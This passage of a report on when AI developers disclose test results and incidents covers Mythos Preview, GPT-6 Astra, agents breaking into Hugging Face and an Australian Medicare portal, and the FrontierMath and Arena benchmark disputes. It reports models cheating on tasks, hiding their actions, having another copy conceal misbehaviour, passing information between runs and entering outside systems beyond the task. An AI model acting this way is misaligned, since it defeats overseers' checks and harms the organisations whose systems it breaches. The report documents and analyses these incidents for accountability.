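| Internal use | 42 days | 73 days | Unknown |
| End of testing | Unknown, probably under 42 days | 38 to 68 days | At least 28 days for the first tests, unknown for the rest |
| Public release | Never started | Never started | 0 days |

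Most of Anthropic's published results are for the final version of the model, but the staff began with an early version. So the company can't have held those results for the full 42 days unless the final version already existed in February. The range for METR depends on whether it finished testing on the first or the last day of March.

Measuring disclosure delay from the date of public release gives Astra a perfect score. The measure can't be applied to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's staff and partners used the model for months.

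### What "cannot rule out" told the public

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also meets the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on several days of tests and the opinions of experts, the company could not rule out the Critical level.

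The post said that Astra existed, that it was a significant advance, and that OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. It also listed new precautions, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

OpenAI did not name the tests, give any scores, or explain which of the two conditions Astra might meet. "Cannot rule out" is also a very weak claim. It would be true whether OpenAI thought the chance that Astra was Critical was 5 percent or 95 percent, and later tests could hardly have proved it wrong.

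But the weak wording also allowed OpenAI to publish so quickly. The company had only a few days of results, and a precise score might have needed correcting. Network defenders got 27 days' warning before the first rollout but did not learn which kinds of software were most at risk.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on September 1, 2026, reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warned that Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both.

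Details published two days later complicate this account. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours and worked on a version that lacked some of the finished product's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defenses in place.

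This matters because both conditions for the Critical rating refer to hardened systems. OpenAI's result and Irregular's can both be right, since OpenAI let Astra run for more than a day with up to 64 copies working on parts of the problem, and the two tests used different targets. Still, anyone who wanted to challenge the rating on September 1 lacked the best evidence against it. The delay did little harm, because it was short and the rollout had not begun.

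### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an outside evaluator, published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, and the model became public 13 days later, on July 9, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. Some customers may have had the model sooner, because OpenAI ran a limited preview first. In its post on the preview, OpenAI promised "an expanded suite of evaluation results" for the broad release.

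The time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was even less stable than the one for Mythos Preview, because it depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
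|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three figures and wrote that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded, based partly on other scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI's staff had to approve the post before publication, so METR could not decide the timing alone.

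METR had trouble measuring both models, but it published its GPT-6 Astra result before the model's public release and its Mythos Preview figure a month after that model was announced. This makes it harder to attribute the Mythos delay to unreliable data. METR may have had different agreements with the two companies, or less time to work on the Mythos figure. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March, was also not published until May 19, according to METR's list of publications.

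### Why Anthropic held back the software flaws

Publishing a description of an unfixed software flaw helps attackers find it. Security researchers therefore usually report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and wait before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives maintainers 90 days to release a fix and then allows 30 more for users to install it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University waits 45 days by default.

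Anthropic promised to publish details no later than "90 plus 45 days" after reporting a flaw. If it reported one on April 7, the deadline would be August 20.

On the day of the announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. They described a few of the fixed ones in full. The oldest of these was a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

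Anthropic also claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of other serious flaws, and acknowledged that withholding the details made some of its claims "difficult to verify". As evidence, it said that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. Readers could not see the reports, so they had to trust both the contractors and Anthropic's account of their work.

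The claim has since gained support. Anthropic (2026) reports on a public dashboard, last updated on November 2, that outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Other Claude models found some of these, so the number does not measure Mythos Preview's performance alone. Readers can also look up flaws whose details are now public, including ones in Linux and in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

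Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 12 percent. An earlier copy of Anthropic's dashboard listed 97 fixes in May. Tens of thousands more candidate flaws were waiting for review. The 135-day promise does not limit this wait, because the period starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw.

OpenAI has also withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, detailed descriptions of their configurations and an explanation of how the attacks worked, because some systems may still have the flaws.

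### How a cryptographic commitment works

To make itself accountable for flaws it could not describe, Anthropic published a *cryptographic commitment* to a number of them. This is a short code that lets a company prove later that it already had a particular document. Larkfield, the invented developer, could use one for a test result as follows:

1. Larkfield writes its report and adds a long string of random characters at the end.
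2. It runs the file through a *hash function*, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one.
3. It publishes the code, called the hash, and keeps the file secret.
4. Months later, it publishes the file, including the random characters.
5. Anyone can run the published file through the same function. If the code matches, this is the file that Larkfield had when it published the hash.

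The random characters in the first step stop people from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the sentence "The model solved 8 of 10 tasks," an outsider could hash that sentence with every number from 0 to 10 and see which of the eleven codes matched. The random characters create far too many possible files to try.

Larkfield can't cheat by preparing two versions of its report and choosing later, because both would need the same hash. Carlini and colleagues give an example hash of 56 characters, or 224 bits, for an unfixed flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs separate. Finding two files that share a hash this long would take about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, or 5 followed by 33 zeros. A computer making a trillion attempts per second would take more than ten thousand times the age of the universe.

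A matching hash therefore proves that the document existed in exactly this form by the time the hash became public, but not that its contents are true. Larkfield could commit to a report full of invented scores, and the hash would still match.

This limitation is less serious for software flaws, since anyone can test the described attack on the old version of the program. A capability score is harder to check because the company may have withdrawn the tested version of the model or never released it.

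Each hash listed on Anthropic's dashboard has a "date committed", but this date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or published the hash. To prove the date, an outsider needs an independent copy of the page from that time, such as one in a web archive.

A company could also commit to several contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's list offers some protection against this because withdrawn entries stay visible, each with its hash and a withdrawal note, so readers can count how many commitments never led to a published document.

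### Should companies disclose during internal use?

The argument for disclosure before release is that a powerful model can do harm long before anyone outside the company can use it. Staff may connect it to the company's own systems and let it work with little supervision. Anthropic came to use Mythos Preview "quite broadly" and often gave it more freedom, with less human involvement, than earlier models, according to a system card passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview system card*. In rare cases the model took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes seemed to hide what they had done.

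OpenAI found similar problems with GPT-5.6 Sol and told METR about them. In some incidents, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR considered it a good sign that OpenAI had noticed and reported the problems, but warned that a later model might just be better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that outsiders can't check for this in an ordinary test before release because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

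Internal use can also speed up the company's own research, so the most important effects of a model might come before its release. And if a company decides against release, as Anthropic did, any duty to publish that starts with release never applies. (Some recent laws cover internal use as well.)

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally in February, but its Risk Report from that month discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. The company's policy is to include an internal model only if it judges that the model adds significant risk beyond that of its public models, so leaving out Mythos Preview may have followed that policy. Still, anyone who relied on the report would have thought that Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model.

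The main argument for delaying disclosure is that early results are often wrong. In the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's later conclusion that these claims "have not held up". Announcing them in March would have misled people about how close AI was to automating research. Epoch AI's comparison of the two versions suggests that an early hacking score would have understated capability.

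Companies also have commercial reasons for silence. Competitors can learn what is possible from an unreleased model's score, and publishing it may attract thieves. Some of the evidence behind a result is itself commercially valuable. Anthropic attributed the advances behind Mythos Preview to its human researchers rather than to help from AI, which supported its conclusion that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. But it wrote that it could not publicly substantiate that attribution because the details were "research-sensitive", so outsiders can't check a claim that bears directly on the danger of internal use.

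It is better to label unstable results as preliminary, as METR did with its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, than to withhold them. Waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy either. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's scores on a medical test 19 days after publishing them. The commercial objection to disclosure is stronger, but it applies mainly to detailed scores and methods. A company would reveal much less by stating that its staff are using a new model and whether that model may have crossed a danger threshold, roughly as OpenAI did on August 7. The company could also publish a hash of the full results the same day, so that readers could later confirm that the results had not been changed. The hash would not help network defenders prepare in the meantime, so the short public statement would still need to include enough information for them to act on.

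## How long companies took to disclose tests that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside organizations' computer systems during tests run by the companies or their contractors. OpenAI linked its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and told Hugging Face the same day. But OpenAI knew about a breach of an Australian government health portal for at least 29 days before telling the government. Google confirmed its case at least seven weeks after learning of it, and only after a newspaper had reported it.

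Counting the delay from the test, as the first section does, works badly here because a company can finish a test without noticing what the model did. The delay includes both the time before the company noticed and the time it then took to disclose what it knew. Better monitoring shortens the first period, but the company decides how long the second one lasts.

| Developer and outside party | Entry (2026) | Developer learned | Outside party told | Public told |
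|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | July 20, after detecting the breach itself | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27, except one not yet reached | July 30 |
| Meta | Unknown | Late July | Unknown | August 5 |
| Google, three companies | May | July | Unknown | September 18 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal (Australian dates) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, by the prime minister |

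These dates give the following delays.

| Case | Not knowing | Knowing before telling the outside party | Knowing before the public heard from anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 days after the breach ended | Same day | None, but 1 day before OpenAI's own statement |
| Anthropic | 85 to 114 days for the earliest incident | 3 days | 6 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Probably under 2 weeks |
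| Google | About 1 to 3 months | Unknown | At least 49 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but said it didn't know which model was behind it. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

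The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19 about activity inside the company's research network. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

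Some OpenAI staff had relevant information weeks before the July breach, so seven days of not knowing is a generous count. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, security staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 they found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7 after some repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote that the significance of the agents' communication with one another had not been apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. These earlier signs do not mean that OpenAI hid the breach.

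In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders and to "help calibrate on what models are now capable of". This statement was less exact than later ones. It called the second model "pre-release", which suggested a product on its way to customers, but OpenAI clarified a week later that the model was a research prototype never intended for release. The imprecision seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of publishing within a day.

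OpenAI published its full report on August 26, the same day as an outside review by METR and Redwood Research and 36 days after the first statement. The report still doesn't name another service where the agents had used a user's account, calling it "Organization 1". Forlini (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not disclosed everything.

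### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, belonging to three organizations in all. Anthropic began the review on a Thursday and had identified all three incidents by Friday. It notified the organizations on Monday and published its post that Thursday, while still trying to reach one of them.

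The two affected organizations had not detected the activity and might never have learned of it if Anthropic had not disclosed it. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that ran the test environments, for leaving those environments connected to the internet. It also acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed their records more thoroughly.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regarded the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue and told all four companies in late July. The OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. Anthropic writes that it notified Irregular on July 27, so its discovery may have led Irregular to check its work for the other companies. The companies then disclosed separately. Meta did so on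 August 5, but press accounts of the shared problem don't say when its test took place or when the affected party heard about it.

Google was the last company to disclose its incidents. It detected them in July and confirmed them only after a *Wall Street Journal* report, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) dates the confirmation to Friday, September 18. Google's security vice president, Heather Adkins, said "we ensured the three entities were made aware", as quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* The quote does not specify when they were told or whether Google or Irregular told them.

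Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google didn't tell the public because the model's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped it, which Google said meant the behavior was not misalignment and did not require disclosure. Misalignment is a poor test for disclosure, because the model had already entered the systems when it stopped, and its alignment has little bearing on its ability to break in. One of Anthropic's three models also stopped on its own after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic published that incident along with the others. Google's claim that the companies suffered no damage is a better argument, although outsiders can't check it without knowing which companies were involved.

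### The Australian Medicare portal

Of the cases with known dates, the Australian one had the longest gap between the developer learning of a breach and telling the affected party. On June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States, so press reports give both dates), an OpenAI agent gained access to nonpublic files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI gave notice 83 days after the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 days because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the notice.

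The breach arose during what OpenAI calls "internal training and evaluation", not in a hacking test. That wording doesn't make clear whether the model was taking a scored test or doing a training exercise. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI's models also accessed the websites of three other Australian agencies, with less serious results. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

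OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. The company therefore knew about the breach when it published its long report on Hugging Face two weeks later.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The review covered billions of runs, so there was a lot to check. But coordinated disclosure of software flaws delays only the public announcement, and the system's owner should be told promptly. A preliminary warning would have let Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, start its own investigation in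 August.

OpenAI's notice was also inaccurate, despite the month of checking. The company wrote in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, in the statement IT-Online relays, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

The government also added some delay. OpenAI had written to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff didn't see the email until the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public five days after that. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Some of those 14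 days went to confirming and fixing the flaw, which was a good reason to wait.

### Official responses

Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable, and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His government set up a taskforce to examine the incident, including whether OpenAI had committed a crime and whether existing laws are suitable for AI agents. The investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

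OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (September 28, 2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. It promised a task force with independent Australian experts to work on better notification. Australia had called on Altman to attend a government inquiry, but OpenAI offered its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. Kwon was to appear before a parliamentary committee on AI on October 6. At the inquiry, OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

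Parliament also obtained the correspondence that makes it possible to measure the Medicare delay. Senator Fatima Payman requested it, and on November 23, 60 days after Albanese's announcement, the minister responsible for Services Australia, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. In the United States, agencies had withheld all 60 pages of records on the framework for reviewing models before release.

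The Hugging Face case raised a different legal problem, because the company had reported a crime before anyone knew who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. In Britain, the escape also prompted Chi Onwurah's letter to the AI minister. Some newer laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents.

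### What the incidents revealed about capability

Before July, the public evidence about AI hacking came mostly from practice targets, such as the UK AI Security Institute's undefended simulated networks. OpenAI's agents then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which had security staff and automated detection. OpenAI wrote that this showed the "theoretical capabilities" measured by tests such as the institute's also applied in the real world. Hugging Face had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and published its account before OpenAI came forward, so the claim doesn't depend only on OpenAI's word. However, one break-in doesn't give a success rate, and Hugging Face did detect the attack.

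The agents also worked together by passing information between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. A published score usually measures how often a model succeeds in independent attempts, so it gives little information about what many copies can do when each builds on the others' discoveries.

Anthropic's models used only basic methods, so the incidents didn't show a new level of skill, but those methods were enough to get into real companies' systems. A model with a modest score on difficult hacking tasks could therefore still do damage. The six runs were about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. This rate is a poor estimate of the danger because it depends on how many runs gave the model both working internet access and a reason to use it.

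The Medicare case is the hardest to predict from a hacking score, because the agent was only trying to answer a question about health spending. A score can show that a model is able to break into a system, but not that it will do so while looking for a statistic. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during hacking tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The incidents are therefore better evidence of the risk inside a developer's test environment than of the risk from the products customers use.

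OpenAI never planned to release the internal prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so no launch would have prompted a system card. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the outside evaluator Apollo Research, argues that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators want outside testing during training, when the developer may be the only one who knows the model exists.

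## Benchmark scores outsiders could not check: o3 on FrontierMath and Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a private set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 the institute that runs the test measured about 10 percent for the released model. The same month, Meta advertised a Llama 4 score on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, but the score came from a version of the model that Meta had not released. The organizations that run the two tests have since changed their rules.

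### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of math problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that o3 could score over 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computation while answering. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test, because the company had not released the model and the problems were private.

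On December 20, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had supported FrontierMath's creation, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). A contractor for Epoch then complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors had not known about the funding. The contractor believed most people thought that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test.

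OpenAI owned the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of them and could see all the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI could therefore decide when the public learned that it had paid for a benchmark Epoch was using to test its models. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

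Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it tested the model on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. Those problems were not ready when OpenAI made its claim.

### Why the released model scored 10 percent

Epoch published its own result for o3 on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), 119 days after it disclosed the funding. Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the scores. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and a score of 10 percent on 290 problems has one of about 2, so the gap is roughly four times what chance would typically produce.

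*More computation* is the best-documented explanation, because Chen himself mentioned the aggressive settings. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI had also published a lower figure for o3 in December, which matched Epoch's result. OpenAI therefore did not hide the lower figure, although most people remembered the higher one. If the lower figure came from ordinary settings, extra computation could account for the whole gap.

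The released o3 also differed from the earlier version. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimized the released model for speed and practical use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a different test and had tried the earlier version, also described the released o3 as a different model. Neither account shows how much the change affected FrontierMath scores.

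*A different problem set* could have contributed, but probably can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290 from a later release. A score of 10 percent on the later set is about 29 solved problems. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the released model would have scored only 16 percent on that set. (This assumes that the later release kept the early problems.)

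Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, the software around the model, but nobody has confirmed this.

Some critics suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the FrontierMath answers. OpenAI had agreed not to use the materials in training, and its staff denied doing so. No one has produced evidence that they were wrong, but the denial was impossible to check at the time because there were no held-out problems to test o3 on.

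### What held-out problems can show

Held-out problems can help reveal this kind of cheating, because a model trained on the answers its company has should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* have since made this comparison for two of OpenAI's later models. Tiers 1 to 3 make up the original benchmark, and Tier 4 is an extra set of exceptionally hard problems.

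| Model and problems | Solved, not held out | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. The 10-point gap on Tiers 1 to 3 favors the problems OpenAI had received, but Epoch found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was statistically significant.

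The comparison assumes that both groups of problems are equally hard, which weakens it. Epoch holds out only 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and if those are easier, they could hide an advantage on the others. Testing rival companies' models on the same two groups would help, since those companies have none of the answers. If a rival's model showed the same gap, that would suggest the groups differ in difficulty.

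For the held-out problems on Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch withholds only the solutions. OpenAI has every question, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. For the 20 held-out problems on Tier 4, Epoch withholds both the questions and the solutions. But anyone who tests a model through a company's servers has to send the company the questions. The contractor who criticized Epoch noted that a company could retrieve them from its logs, but thought this unlikely.

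### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type a request and see answers from two anonymous models. They vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a score with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that takes the strength of each opponent into account. On the usual scale, a model with a score *d* points above its opponent's should win with probability

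1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

A lead of 20 points therefore means winning about 53 percent of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64 percent.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by Willison, gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that Meta was offering a different version for download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had optimized the leaderboard version for conversation.

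The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the model's matchups so that people could see what voters had preferred. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please human voters. They also added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop in rank exaggerates the drop in quality, because many models had nearly the same score.

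Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and criticized Meta in the same interview, but his account fits what the testers found.

### The audit of Chatbot Arena

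About three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the whole leaderboard favored a few large companies. They combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing in secret, they also collected about 5,800 matchups from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it.

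The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the weeks before Llama 4's release, and 10 to Google. Counting a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic labs. A company could test many variants, see all the scores and publish only the best, which is selective reporting as the first section uses the term. The researchers could not see Meta's private scores, so they could not tell how much Meta had gained from this.

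Singh and colleagues then tried the tactic themselves. They submitted two copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Private testing also gives companies data about what voters ask and like. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) had together received less than a third. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the training data from zero to 70 percent increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

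Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and also that the study included Cohere's own private variants from the period.

### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, meaning that chance typically moves it by about that much. That standard error is realistic, since the two identical copies of Aya had 95 percent margins of error of about 20 points either way, which is about two standard errors.

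Chance will raise the scores of some of the 27 variants and lower others. The average of all the scores is about right, but the company publishes the highest one. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The published score is therefore too high by about 2.0 × 10 = 20 points, even though no variant is better than the others.

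| Variants tested | Expected highest score, in standard errors above the true value | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

The first few extra variants inflate the score the most. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit, such as three private variants at a time, which would cut the overstatement in this example from 20 points to 8.

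The errors might not be independent. If that month's voters happened to like chatty answers, all 27 scores could be too high, and picking the best would not add to this shared error. If half of each score's variance were shared, the overstatement from picking the best would fall to about 14 points.

The variants might also differ in quality. If their true scores and the errors each had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 28 points above the average. About half of that lead would reflect real quality, because the company would tend to pick a variant that was both better and luckier than average.

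When the site retests the winner, the new votes are as likely to understate its ability as to overstate it, so a score based only on them is correct on average, about 20 points below the published one. If the site combines old and new votes, the overstatement shrinks gradually, to 10 points once there are as many new votes as old and to 5 once there are three times as many.

Retesting would not have removed all of Meta's advantage, though. A model tuned to please voters will keep scoring well, so its score can be accurate for that version and still mislead people who download a different one.

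### The operators' reply

Arena answered that private testing raises a score by only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes come in. The claim is plausible. If each vote is treated as a coin toss between equally good models, the standard error is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, that is about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 variants would be about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the highest score among 27 variants would be about 22 points too high. The effect depends heavily on how many votes a model has when the company announces its score. Companies advertise scores at launch, before many new votes have come in to correct them.

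The operators had a stronger objection to a simulation in the paper. Singh and colleagues wrote in one place that testing 10 variants would raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 would raise it by about 50. These can't both be right for the same simulation, since more variants should give a larger gain. Sampling error of 10 points is too small to produce either number, and a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would need scores that varied by about 65 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators wrote that the result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that benchmarks are partly meant to find the better of two different models.

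They also objected to the experiment with identical copies, because the two margins of error overlapped. They were right that a gap of 17 points is ordinary for two copies of the same model. But the tactic works because such gaps are ordinary. A company that published only the higher score, 1069, would gain about 8 points over the average of the two without improving its model.

On fairness, Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear.

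Arena also objected to the training experiment, because ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to a fixed set of 500 questions, rather than live votes.

### What Arena changed

In September 2025, Arena began marking some scores as "preliminary", according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A score gets this label if the company tested the model anonymously before release, and keeps it until Arena has collected enough new votes. This is the retest described above, although Arena doesn't say how many votes are enough. In its reply to the researchers, Arena had said it planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only for companies that tested more than 10 models at once.

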